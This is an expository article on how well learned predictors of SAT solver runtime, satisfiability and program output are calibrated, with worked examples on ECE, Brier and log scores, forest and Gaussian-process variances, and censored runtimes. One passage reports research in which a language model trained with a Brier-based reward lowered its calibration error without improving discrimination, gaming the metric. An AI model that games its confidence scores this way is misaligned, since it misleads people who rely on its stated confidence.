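# Calibration of learned predictors of runtime, satisfiability and program output under distribution shift

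## Confidence in the result of a computation, and what a new instance family changes

Machine-learned models can predict the result of a computation without running it. Given a logical formula, a model can estimate how long a program will take to decide whether the formula has a solution, or it can predict the answer directly. Given source code and an input, it can predict what the code will print. People want these predictions because the computation itself may take hours or never end. Some predictions are wrong, so a useful model also outputs a confidence, which helps only if it matches how often the model is right. A model's confidence can match its accuracy well on the kind of input it was trained on but poorly on other kinds.

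### Formulas, solvers and families

Much of the research concerns Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list conditions, at least one of which must hold. Take the three clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y". The third requires y to be false, so the first requires x to be true, which violates the second. No setting satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Each added variable doubles the number of possible settings, so 300 variables allow 2^300, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. Whether one can exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in November 2026, when Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covered the proof of an algebraic counterpart.

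A solver is a program that settles such inputs exactly. When it outputs "satisfiable", it also prints a setting that works. When it outputs "unsatisfiable", SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires a proof that a separate program can check. So once a run finishes, the right answer is known, which makes SAT a good place to study confidence. But not every run finishes. By the counts in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), 62 of the 400 formulas in that year's contest had no known answer. In 2026 the winner of the main track solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

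An instance is one concrete input, such as a formula, and an instance family is a set of instances from one source or generator. In the random 3-SAT family, each clause combines three randomly chosen variables. Other families encode scheduling problems, attacks on ciphers, or checks of whether two circuit designs compute the same function. The competition formulas in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) range from a few hundred variables to 50 million. The Global Benchmark Database (Iser and Jabs, 2024) provides categories and labels for instances.

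Models predict three kinds of things about such inputs: a runtime, a yes or no (for example, whether a formula is satisfiable or a program halts), and an output, such as the text a program prints. Confidence is a single probability for a yes or no or an output, and an interval or a whole distribution for a runtime. Size alone is a poor guide to runtime, and *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) points to extreme variation among instances of equal size. Its regression models predict the logarithm of the runtime from features, which are measurements of the instance that are quick to compute. The paper collects 138 such features for SAT.

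### What the probability of a fixed answer means

A formula's satisfiability is fixed, as is the existence of a proof for a mathematical statement, the case that *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) discusses. The probability reflects the information available to the model. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, traces every probability to two steps, in which someone reduces the case to an abstraction and a predictor turns the abstraction into a number. For a formula, the abstraction may be its list of features, and an output of 0.7 is then a prediction that 70% of formulas with the same features are satisfiable.

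A model with different features groups the formulas differently, so it can give the same formula a probability of 0.3, and both models can still be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make this point about two rain forecasts for the same day.

### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and discrimination

Write C for the confidence and Z for the outcome, with Z = 1 if the predicted event is true and Z = 0 if not. The model is calibrated if, for every value c that it outputs,

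P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c.

If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, we should expect 80 to be right (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The probability in the definition is taken over a population of instances, so calibration depends on both the model and the population. An unchanged model can therefore lose calibration when the population changes.

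Runtime forecasts need a definition of calibration that applies to whole distributions. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, auto-calibration, from a weak one, marginal calibration. A model is auto-calibrated if the instances that receive the same forecast distribution have runtimes that follow that distribution. It is marginally calibrated if its forecasts, averaged over all instances, match the overall distribution of runtimes. Suppose half the formulas take one second and half take 1,000 seconds, and a model swaps the two forecasts. The model is wrong about every formula but is still marginally calibrated, because the average of its forecasts matches the overall distribution.

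Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals or under the stated bounds, is easier to check. Intervals at the 90% level should contain 90% of the runtimes, though a run stopped early complicates the count because it gives only a lower limit on its runtime. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from zero to 5,000 seconds contains every finished run in the SAT Competition's main track. Such an interval isn't sharp, meaning narrow, and sharpness counts in a runtime model's favor only if its intervals also have the stated coverage.

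Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51 has a perfect AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration.

### Three scores, and a forecast that games one of them

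Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b the share of them that came true and conf_b their mean confidence. Suppose a classifier assigns 50 formulas a 0.9 probability of being satisfiable, and 40 of them are. It assigns another 50 a probability of 0.6, and 35 of them are satisfiable. Each bin is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. But the forecasts add up to 75, which is exactly the number of satisfiable formulas. Höltgen's definition of calibration requires only that the totals match on a given set of cases, so these forecasts count as calibrated on the full hundred. They would be useful to someone who needs to know how many formulas have solutions, but would mislead someone who treats the two groups differently.

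The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and the log score is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − z_i)²

Log score = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i(observed result)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a model forecasts 0.99 for an event that doesn't occur, its Brier score is 0.98 and its log score is 4.6. If it forecasts 1, its log score is infinite. Both scores have their lowest expected value when the model outputs the true conditional probabilities. The log score also applies to runtimes, with a probability density in place of the probability.

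A model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing one instance from another. Let r be the base rate, the share of instances for which the event is true, and suppose a model outputs r every time. All its predictions fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence both equal r, so the ECE is zero apart from sampling error. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The Brier score is r(1 − r), which Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) use as the baseline in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. In their example, GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of a set of programming problems, so predicting 0.72 every time gives a Brier score of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. Their skill score is the fraction by which a model improves on the baseline, and they mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

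*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an identity in which expected squared error equals the uncertainty of the outcome, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate. Miscalibration is the mean squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of the outcome when that forecast is made. Discrimination is the variance of those frequencies across forecasts. A constant forecast of r has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its expected squared error is r(1 − r).

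*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, on a finite test set, a constant forecast can get a better ECE than the true probabilities, and that the same problem affects several related measures. For example, 100 forecasts might all be correct as probabilities, slightly different from each other, and near 0.5. If each falls in its own bin, every bin holds a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the gap between forecast and outcome is about 0.5 in each bin, and so is the ECE. A constant forecast of 0.5 puts all 100 outcomes in one bin and typically gets an ECE of about 0.04. Wider bins reduce this effect, but an ECE reported without a Brier score or an AUROC is still weak evidence about a predictor.

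Calibration can improve without discrimination in practice too. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the negative Brier loss of its stated confidence. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted probability among the few confidence values it stated most often until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

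### Where the uncertainty comes from

Many solvers make random choices, so the same formula may take 3 seconds on one run and 400 on the next. Even a perfect model of the solver could predict only a distribution of runtimes. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and no amount of training data removes it. It doesn't affect predictions of satisfiability, because a correct solver reaches the same answer whatever its random seed.

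Uncertainty from limited data is epistemic. A model whose training data includes only twelve formulas of a certain kind gives an unreliable estimate of the fraction that are satisfiable, and 12,000 such formulas would make the estimate more reliable. Uncertainty from limited features is harder to classify as epistemic or aleatoric. If two formulas have identical features but different answers, more formulas do not help, but another feature might. *JUCAL* (2026) classifies such overlap as aleatoric uncertainty but notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. Some of the apparently irreducible noise in a runtime model's predictions may therefore come from using too few features.

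Uncertainty about a new instance family does not quite fit the usual division into reducible and irreducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden quantity with two equally likely values affects only inputs that never occur in the training data. Uncertainty about that quantity stays at log 2, the same as for a fair coin flip, however large the training set grows, but a single observation from outside the training distribution removes it. The paper therefore adds a category for uncertainty that shrinks only with data from a different source. Similarly, training on a million more random 3-SAT formulas may not settle how well a model will perform on formulas derived from circuit designs. Uncertainty estimates that simply fall as the training set grows will miss this, so a model's estimated confidence can rise even for a family absent from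 its training data.

### Three ways a new family can differ

In a shift of features, the values of the features x change, but P(y | x), the probability of the result y given those features, stays the same. The easy random 3-SAT formulas in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) have 10 to 40 variables, so formulas with several hundred are far outside the training data of a model trained on them. The true P(y | x) would remain calibrated under such a shift, but a learned approximation may not, because its errors may cancel out over the training formulas but not over the new ones.

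In a base-rate shift, P(y) changes but the distribution of formulas within each class, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, stays the same. Base rates differ widely between families. In the test set of 100 formulas in *Learning How to Cube* (2026), 28 of the 34 hard random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable, against 22 of the other 66. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and outputs 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. If only the base rate changes, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the odds of satisfiability in the new family. The correct probability becomes 0.92 among the hard random formulas and 0.54 among the rest. Benchmarks often miss this problem. The tests in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* keep exactly half the formulas satisfiable in every difficulty tier, including those from an unfamiliar family, so they can measure accuracy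 on new features but not the effect of a new base rate.

The kind of shift depends partly on the model's input features. As the number of clauses per variable rises, random formulas go from nearly all satisfiable to nearly all unsatisfiable. A change in this ratio is a shift in features for a model that takes the ratio as input, but for a model that doesn't, it is a change in the base rate that the inputs don't explain. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found that language models kept answering "satisfiable" even at ratios where virtually no formula is, with OpenAI's o1 (2024) only a partial exception. That result concerns the models' answers, not any confidence they stated.

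The most damaging shift changes P(y | x) itself, so that a feature that used to predict the result no longer does, or predicts the opposite. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) deliberately created such a shift in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, using numerical optimisation rather than SAT. Their model predicted how often one search algorithm beats another on a given function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them changes the features but does not change how often each one wins. The model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 on the original functions to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both sets. A test on the original functions alone would therefore have picked the model that did worse after the shift.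 R² measures accuracy, so these results do not show how the shift affected calibration.

### One forecast, two families

A real change of family usually mixes these shifts, but a simple example shows how calibration can break. A classifier outputs 0.7 for every formula. Half the formulas come from family A, of which 90% are satisfiable, and half from family B, of which 50% are. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on this mixture, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If all the formulas come from one family instead, its output is off by 0.2, too low for A and too high for B.

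| | Mixture | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share satisfiable | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Brier score of the family's own base rate | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Log score | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The classifier is underconfident on A and overconfident on B, by 20 percentage points in each case. Its Brier and log scores still improve when only A arrives, because A is easier to forecast. Someone who watched only the Brier score would see it fall from 0.21 to 0.13 and conclude that all was well. Comparing the classifier with a forecast of each family's own base rate reveals the error, because the classifier's Brier score is 0.04 (0.20 squared) higher in both families.

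A better classifier would tell the families apart and output 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Its Brier score on the mixture is 0.17, and it stays calibrated however the proportions of A and B change. Gopalan and Hu describe the general requirement, multicalibration, as calibration within each of many chosen subgroups as well as over the whole population. The guarantee covers only the subgroups that someone chose and had data for. If formulas arrive from a family C, with features resembling those of A but only 20% of them satisfiable, the better classifier gives them 0.9 and is off by 70 percentage points. The constant prediction of 0.7 would have been off by 50.

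## Variance estimates in regression models of solver runtime

A regression model of solver runtime can predict a variance along with the runtime, which gives an interval around the prediction. The reliability of that interval on a new instance family depends on how the model computes the variance.

Researchers have predicted runtimes by regression since at least the mid-1990s, mostly with models that output one number. In 2006, *Performance Prediction and Automated Tuning of Randomized and Parametric Algorithms*, by Hutter, Hamadi and colleagues, extended the approach to randomized solvers. A later study by Hutter and colleagues defined an empirical performance model more broadly, as a function that returns a probability distribution over runtimes for each instance. Two of the study's models, an approximate Gaussian process and a random forest, output a variance. Automatic configuration programs,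 which search for good solver settings, can use this variance to identify uncertain predictions. Researchers can also use the predictions in place of real solver runs when they compare configuration programs. According to *What are EPMs?*, this cuts each evaluation to under a second.

### From features to log runtime

A University of British Columbia project page describes how to build a runtime model. The researcher chooses features that may correlate with the solver's speed, draws sample instances, runs the solver on them, records the features and runtimes, and fits a regression model. The model then predicts the runtime of a new instance from its features alone. Some features are counts, such as the numbers of variables and clauses. Others come from running a simple search program on the formula for two seconds and recording its progress.

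The model's target, y, is the base-10 logarithm of the runtime in seconds, so 10 seconds becomes 1 and 1,000 seconds becomes 3. An error of 1 in y is a factor of ten in runtime, whether the true runtime is one second or an hour. For each instance, the model outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for y. If y follows a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ, and raising 10 to the power of each endpoint converts the interval to seconds.

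### The Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process predicts from similarity. Hutter and colleagues measure the similarity of two instances x and x′ with

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ λ_l · (x_l − x′_l)²)

The sum runs over the features, and the weight λ_l, which the model fits to the data, sets how much feature l counts. Similarity is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a new instance, let k be the list of its similarities to the training instances, K the table of similarities among the training instances, y the list of their log runtimes, and τ² the variance of the noise. Then

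μ = kᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ² = 1 + τ² − kᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k

Before the model has any data, the variance is 1 + τ², and similar training instances reduce it. With one training instance and τ² = 0.1, a new instance with the same features has a variance of 1.1 − 1/1.1, or 0.19. At a similarity of 0.5 the variance is 0.87, and at a similarity of zero it is 1.1. On the runtime scale, the 90% interval extends from the central prediction by a factor of 5 in each direction when the features are the same, and by a factor of 53 when the similarity is zero.

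The runtimes y appear in the equation for the mean, but they affect the variance only through the fitted weights and the noise level, which is the same for every input. Two new formulas with equally close neighbors therefore get the same variance, even if one formula's neighbors all took about a minute to solve and the other's took anywhere from a second to an hour.

### The random-forest variance

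A regression tree applies a sequence of single-feature tests to an instance, such as whether a formula has more than 500 variables, until the instance reaches a leaf. It predicts the average log runtime of the training instances in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Hutter and colleagues used ten trees. They chose each split from a random half of the features and stopped splitting a node once it held only a handful of instances.

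Their addition was to store the variance of the log runtimes in each leaf as well as the mean. For a new instance, tree b gives a mean μ_b and a variance σ_b². The forest treats its B trees as equally likely, which gives

μ = (1/B) · Σ μ_b

σ² = (1/B) · Σ σ_b² + (1/B) · Σ (μ_b − μ)²

The first term of the variance is the average spread within the leaves, which comes from differences among formulas that a tree groups together and from any randomness in the solver. The second term is the disagreement between the trees.

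Suppose three trees predict log runtimes of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, each with a variance of 0.04. The mean is 1.4, or about 25 seconds. The squared distances from the mean are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.187, so the total variance is 0.04 + 0.187 = 0.227. The standard deviation is 0.476, and the 90% interval runs from about 4 to 152 seconds. If all three trees had predicted 1.4, the variance would have been 0.04 and the interval about 12 to 54 seconds.

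The single variance leaves out some of the trees' information. Two trees predict 10 and 16 seconds and one predicts 100, so a runtime near 40 seconds is less likely than a normal curve centered on 25 implies. The variance also affects the expected runtime, which is 46 seconds under the normal curve, above 25 because a few slow runs raise the average. An error in the variance would therefore affect any budget of computing time based on the forecast.

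A leaf with a single training instance has no spread, so Hutter and colleagues raise any leaf variance below 0.01 to 0.01. Every 90% interval therefore extends at least a factor of 1.46 above and below the central prediction. They also choose each split threshold at random from the gap between neighboring training values, whereas standard trees use the midpoint. If neighboring training formulas have 200 and 600 variables, any threshold between 200 and 600 separates them equally well, but a standard tree always splits at 400. With random thresholds, different trees send a 400-variable formula to different leaves, so their predictions differ more inside gaps in the data.

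### Errors on new instances

Hutter and colleagues tested the models on 11 algorithms for SAT, mixed integer programming and the travelling salesperson problem. The abstract lists 35 instance distributions, which matches the number of algorithm and instance set pairings in the results. They stopped any run that reached one hour and recorded its runtime as one hour. They used 10-fold cross-validation, splitting each instance set into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

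For the solver Minisat 2.0 on a mixture of industrial, handmade and random competition formulas, the forest had a root mean squared error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. The approximate Gaussian process had an error of 0.92, or a factor of about 8. The runtimes spanned almost six orders of magnitude, and always predicting their average would have given an error of about 1.8. The task was easier than that range suggests because at least half the runs hit the time limit, so their recorded runtimes were the same.

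These tests use new instances from families that are already in the training data. If one generator contributed 40 formulas to the mixture, random folds put about 36 of them in the training data each time, and the chance that all 40 land in the same test fold is practically zero. To test on a new family, a researcher has to remove every formula from that generator before training.

*Online Appendix for AIJ Article "Algorithm Runtime Prediction"* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2013) suggests how much it may help to train on formulas closely related to the test formulas. The appendix repeats the study's tests with two folds, so the models train on half the instances instead of nine tenths. The forest's error for Minisat rose from 0.51 to 0.67 on handmade formulas and from 0.52 to 0.69 on industrial ones, but only from 0.37 to 0.41 on random ones. Handmade and industrial collections combine many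 sources, so a smaller training set may contain few formulas related to some of the test formulas. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, and it measures accuracy, not calibration.

### Whether the variances matched the errors

Hutter and colleagues scored the variances with the log likelihood, for which higher is better. They print it as

Σ log φ((y_i − μ_i)/σ_i)

where φ is the standard normal density. This formula lacks a term. The log density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ also includes −log σ, which penalizes wide intervals. Without it, a model can improve its score just by increasing σ.

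For the three-tree forecast, the printed formula gives a score of −1.71 if the true runtime is 100 seconds. Multiplying the standard deviation by ten raises the score to −0.93, even though the 90% interval then runs from under a microsecond to more than 50 years. When the missing term is included, the same change lowers the score from −0.97 to −2.49.

The error is probably only in the printed formula, which omits a term that the published scores evidently include. Under that formula, neither an instance's score nor an average can exceed −0.92, but the forest's average score for Minisat on the competition mixture is −0.33.

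A log likelihood depends on both the prediction errors and the predicted standard deviations, so it needs a baseline. A natural baseline makes the same predictions but uses one standard deviation for every instance, equal to the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the test set. It scores about −1.42 − ln(RMSE), and it has a slight advantage because its standard deviation is computed from the test results. The last column below gives the baseline's score, and the other numbers come from the study and its appendix.

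| Algorithm and instances | Model | RMSE | Log likelihood | With one fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat, mixed competition formulas | Forest | 0.47 | −0.33 | −0.66 |
| | Gaussian process | 0.92 | −4.78 | −1.34 |
| LK-H, random travelling salesperson problems | Forest | 0.67 | −1.16 | −1.02 |
| | Gaussian process | 0.61 | −46.04 | −0.92 |
| CPLEX, conservation planning problems | Forest | 0.02 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
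| | Gaussian process | 0.03 | 2.00 | 2.1 |

The forest's variances scored better than the fixed width on the competition mixture, so they contained information about which predictions were uncertain. The same is true of 13 of the 17 SAT pairings. The Gaussian process scored worse than its fixed width on all 17. Its score on the competition mixture was about the same as if it had assigned every formula a standard deviation of 0.29, when the typical error was 0.92.

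On SAT, the random forest had both the lower error and the better log likelihood, but on randomly generated travelling salesperson problems the Gaussian process had the lower error and by far the worse log likelihood. Hutter and colleagues describe the results for confidence as qualitatively similar to those for the mean predictions, which fits the SAT results but not the travelling salesperson results. The Gaussian process's log likelihood of −46 with LK-H is what it would get if its predicted standard deviation were about 0.06 on every instance, a tenth of its typical error. This may not be a fault of Gaussian processes in general, since the model was an approximation that used only 300 training instances to keep the computation manageable.

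The forest could also be badly underconfident. On the conservation planning problems, its errors were so small that its log likelihood depends almost entirely on the predicted standard deviations. The log likelihood of 0.23 implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.3, whereas the actual error was 0.02. This was the only one of the 35 pairings in which the Gaussian process had the better log likelihood.

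The time limit makes even the forest's good score on the competition mixture hard to interpret. When every training run in a leaf stopped at one hour, the leaf's variance is zero before the floor raises it to 0.01. A test formula that also hits the limit can then score as high as 1.38, although its true runtime is unknown. If half the formulas scored that well, the rest would have to average about −2.0 for the overall score to be −0.33. The overall score therefore can't establish that the intervals were good for runs that finished.

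### Far from the training data

All these scores come from the same kind of folds, so they don't measure how accurate the variances are on a new family. The variance formulas do show what variance each model outputs there.

In a Gaussian process with this similarity function, every entry of k shrinks toward zero as an instance moves away from the training data. The variance then returns to its starting value, 1 + τ², and the mean returns to zero, which is one second on this scale. Software often centers the runtimes first and fits the starting variance, so the forecast returns to roughly the overall distribution of training runtimes. For Minisat on the competition mixture, whose log runtimes have a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.8, that would give a 90% interval from 0.2 seconds to about two days. This interval is wide enough to cover most families about as hard as the training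 mixture, but it would miss a family whose formulas take a week each.

The variance increases only if the new instance is far from the training data in the features the model uses. Hutter and colleagues discard any feature that is constant across the training data, so the model cannot distinguish a new family that differs only in that feature. The result is almost the same for a feature with a fitted weight near zero. When the code that computes a feature fails or runs out of time, they substitute the feature's training average. An unusually large formula could therefore be given average values for the features that would have distinguished it.

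A random forest can predict a high variance for a formula that falls in a gap in the training data. Suppose a forest's only feature is the number of variables, and it is trained on ten formulas with 200 variables, which all took 10 seconds, and ten with 600 variables, which all took 1,000 seconds. With many trees and random thresholds, half the trees group a formula with 400 variables with the smaller formulas, and half group it with the larger ones. The predicted base-10 log of its runtime has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.01, so the 90% interval runs from about 2 to 4,500 seconds.

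For a formula with 1,000 variables, every tree predicts 1,000 seconds, because the trees draw thresholds only between observed values and so none can lie above 600. Since the trees agree, the variance is at its floor of 0.01, and the interval runs from 685 to 1,460 seconds. The forecast for 10,000 variables would be the same. If runtime keeps growing by a factor of 100 for every 400 variables, the true runtime for 1,000 variables is 100,000 seconds, more than a day. Hutter and colleagues write that random thresholds make the variance grow with distance from the observed data, but this is true only in gaps between observed values, not beyond the largest or smallest value.

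With 138 features instead of one, an unfamiliar formula may be extreme on some features and ordinary on others. Trees that split on different features may then disagree, and the variance may rise. This isn't guaranteed, because every tree in this forest trains on the full data set, so all of them have the same gaps. Disagreement measures how much the prediction depends on the random choices made while growing the trees, so an error shared by all the trees doesn't increase it. The forest also can't predict a mean above the longest recorded runtime, which here is one hour.

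In an appendix experiment, Hutter and colleagues cut off every training run after one second and then predicted runtimes that could be much longer. For CPLEX on a varied set of mixed integer programs, a forest that ignored the unfinished runs had an error of 2.6 and a log likelihood of −57, which implies errors of about ten times the predicted standard deviation. A second forest, which used estimated runtimes for the unfinished runs, had a lower error of 2.0 but also a lower log likelihood of −195, which implies errors of about twenty standard deviations. The estimated runtimes were nearly all alike, just above the cutoff, so the trees varied too little and the predictions were overconfident. The second method had the lower error on all seven instance sets and the worse log likelihood on five of them.

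## Predicting whole runtime distributions, including from unfinished runs

A mean and a variance give a rough interval, but some decisions depend on the probability that a solver will finish by a particular time, which requires predicting the whole runtime distribution. The slow end is the hardest to learn because researchers usually stop long runs before they finish. A model that handles these censored runs poorly can be miscalibrated even on the family of instances it was trained on.

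### How unfinished runs bias a model

Suppose a solver's runtimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 seconds, and an experimenter stops every run at 500 seconds. Out of 1,000 runs, about 393 finish. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual shortcuts for the other 607, which are to record them as 500 seconds, record them as ten times the limit, or discard them.

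Recording the unfinished runs as 500 seconds gives an average of 393 seconds. Discarding them gives 229 seconds, because only the fast runs remain. Recording them as 5,000 seconds gives 3,123 seconds. Dividing the total time spent on all the runs, about 393,000 seconds, by the 393 that finished gives the correct average of 1,000 seconds.

The error also affects any confidence based on these averages. The table shows the result of using an exponential distribution with each mean to set a bound that should hold for 90% of runs.

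| Treatment of unfinished runs | Estimated mean (seconds) | Stated 90% bound (seconds) | Runs actually under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 229 | 528 | 41% |
| Record as 500 | 393 | 906 | 60% |
| Record as 5,000 | 3,123 | 7,191 | 99.9% |
| Total time / finished runs | 1,000 | 2,303 | 90% |

### The censored likelihood

The division in the last row is a special case of a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when a study ends before all its patients have died. A finished run contributes the model's probability density at its runtime, f(t). A stopped run contributes the survival probability S(t), which is the chance that a run lasts longer than t. With δ = 1 for a finished run and δ = 0 for a stopped one, the likelihood of the data is

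L = Π f(t_i)^δ_i · S(t_i)^(1−δ_i)

For an exponential distribution with mean β, f(t) = e^(−t/β)/β and S(t) = e^(−t/β). If d runs finished, the log-likelihood is −d · ln β − (Σ t_i)/β, which is highest at β = (Σ t_i)/d, the total time divided by the number of finished runs.

The example works because the runtimes really are exponential. The data would be the same if every stopped run had been about to finish at 501 seconds, or if none of them would ever have finished. All the model's predictions beyond 500 seconds come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

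The method also assumes that, among instances with the same features, the stopping time carries no information about how much longer the run would have taken. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption, but running several solvers in parallel and stopping them all when one finishes, which Tornede and colleagues mention as a common practice, may violate it. On an easy formula, the first solver might finish after 3 seconds and cut off a second that would have finished after 4. If the features don't show that the formula was easy, the model treats the second solver's run as an ordinary one that lasted more than 3 seconds, and overestimates its runtime.

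### Survival forests and the choice of a solver

Run2Survive, the method in the paper of that name, uses survival analysis to choose a solver for each instance. It trains one random survival forest per solver. An ordinary runtime forest can store a mean and a variance in each leaf, but a survival forest stores a curve. At each time t_i when a run in the leaf finished, let d_i be the number of runs that finished then and Y_i the number still going just before. The leaf's cumulative hazard and survival curve are

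H(t) = Σ d_i / Y_i, over all t_i up to t

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

In a leaf with five runs, three might finish after 10, 40 and 200 seconds while the other two hit a limit of 1,000 seconds. The cumulative hazard H at 200 seconds is then 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.783, so the estimated share still running, S = e^(−H), is 0.46. The actual share is 0.40, and the estimate gets closer to it in larger leaves. The forest averages H over its trees.

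With a curve for each solver, the program can account for the risk of a timeout. For example, if the limit is 1,000 seconds, solver A might always take 500 seconds, while solver B takes 10 seconds with probability 0.6 and otherwise runs until the limit. B has the lower average time, 406 seconds. But researchers often score solver selection by PAR10, which counts a timeout as ten times the limit. B's average score is then 4,006, compared with 500 for A. Run2Survive can minimize expected runtime, expected PAR10, or a function in between, such as a power of the runtime, which it tunes on the training data.

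Under PAR10, B is the better choice only if its probability of timing out is below about 5%. Forecasting 3% when the true probability is 10% therefore leads to choosing the wrong solver.

Tornede and colleagues tested the method on 26 scenarios from ASlib, a benchmark library for choosing among solvers, in which up to 73.5% of the runs were censored. The version with a tuned function beat the single best solver in 25 scenarios and all five older selection methods in 12. The version that minimizes expected PAR10 beat all five in 13 scenarios, and the version that minimizes expected runtime did so in 8. The study measured how good the choices were but did not check the calibration of the predictions, for example whether 30% of the runs given a 30% chance of timing out did time out.

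Choosing solvers well is weak evidence that a method's runtime forecasts are calibrated. Three of the five older methods did best when they recorded each timed-out run as taking exactly the time limit, even though this biases runtimes downward. A bias that lowers the forecasts for all solvers may leave the solvers' predicted order unchanged.

Correcting the bias can make the choices worse. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*, studied programs that learn while choosing solvers. These programs favor the solver with the lowest plausible runtime so that they keep trying solvers whose runtimes are uncertain. To allow for timeouts recorded at the limit C, Tornede and colleagues multiplied the width of a solver's confidence bound by 1 + 2 · ln(C) · √N, where N is its number of timeouts. With a limit of 5,000 seconds,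 one timeout makes the bound 18 times as wide and four make it 35 times as wide. The lowest plausible runtime then drops so far that the program chooses solvers that have timed out over solvers that never have. The wider bounds have a theoretical guarantee but are too wide to be useful.

### A new time limit is a shift too

Suppose someone trains a survival forest on the exponential runtimes above, with the limit at 500 seconds, and then uses it for the same solver and formulas with a limit of 5,000. The forest's curve stays flat after the last finished run, so it still gives a run a 61% chance of being unfinished at 5,000 seconds, when the true chance is 0.7%. An exponential model trained with the censored likelihood would get this right, but only because it assumes the correct shape for the distribution. Moving to a shorter limit doesn't cause this problem, because the curve already covers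 the shorter times.

The time limit and the formulas often change together. The SAT scenarios in ASlib have limits from 1,200 to 5,000 seconds, so a model trained on one scenario and applied to another may face both shifts. *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that take graphs as input, also includes SAT runtimes cut off at a time limit, and warns that the true runtimes are longer by an unknown amount. It scores runtime predictions by their error in log time, which measures accuracy but not calibration.

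### DistNet: a network that outputs a distribution

A leaf of a survival forest mixes runs from different instances. For a randomized solver, it can be more useful to predict the distribution of runtimes on one instance, for example to decide when to restart the solver. *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2018) introduces DistNet, a small neural network that does this. The user picks a shape for the distribution, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the runtime follows a normal distribution. The network passes the instance's features through two layers of 16 units and outputs the parameters of that shape, which for a log-normal are the median s and the spread σ of the log runtime.

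Earlier methods fitted a distribution to each training instance's runtimes, then trained a regression model to predict the fitted parameters. This penalizes parameter errors of the same size equally, even when their effects on the likelihood of the runtimes differ greatly. For example, if the true σ is 1 and a model predicts 0.9, the average negative log likelihood rises by only 0.01. If the true σ is 0.15 and the model predicts 0.05, it rises by 2.9. DistNet trains directly on the negative log likelihood of the observed runtimes, so it penalizes the second error more heavily. It also needs no separate fit for each instance, so it can learn from instances with only a few runs.

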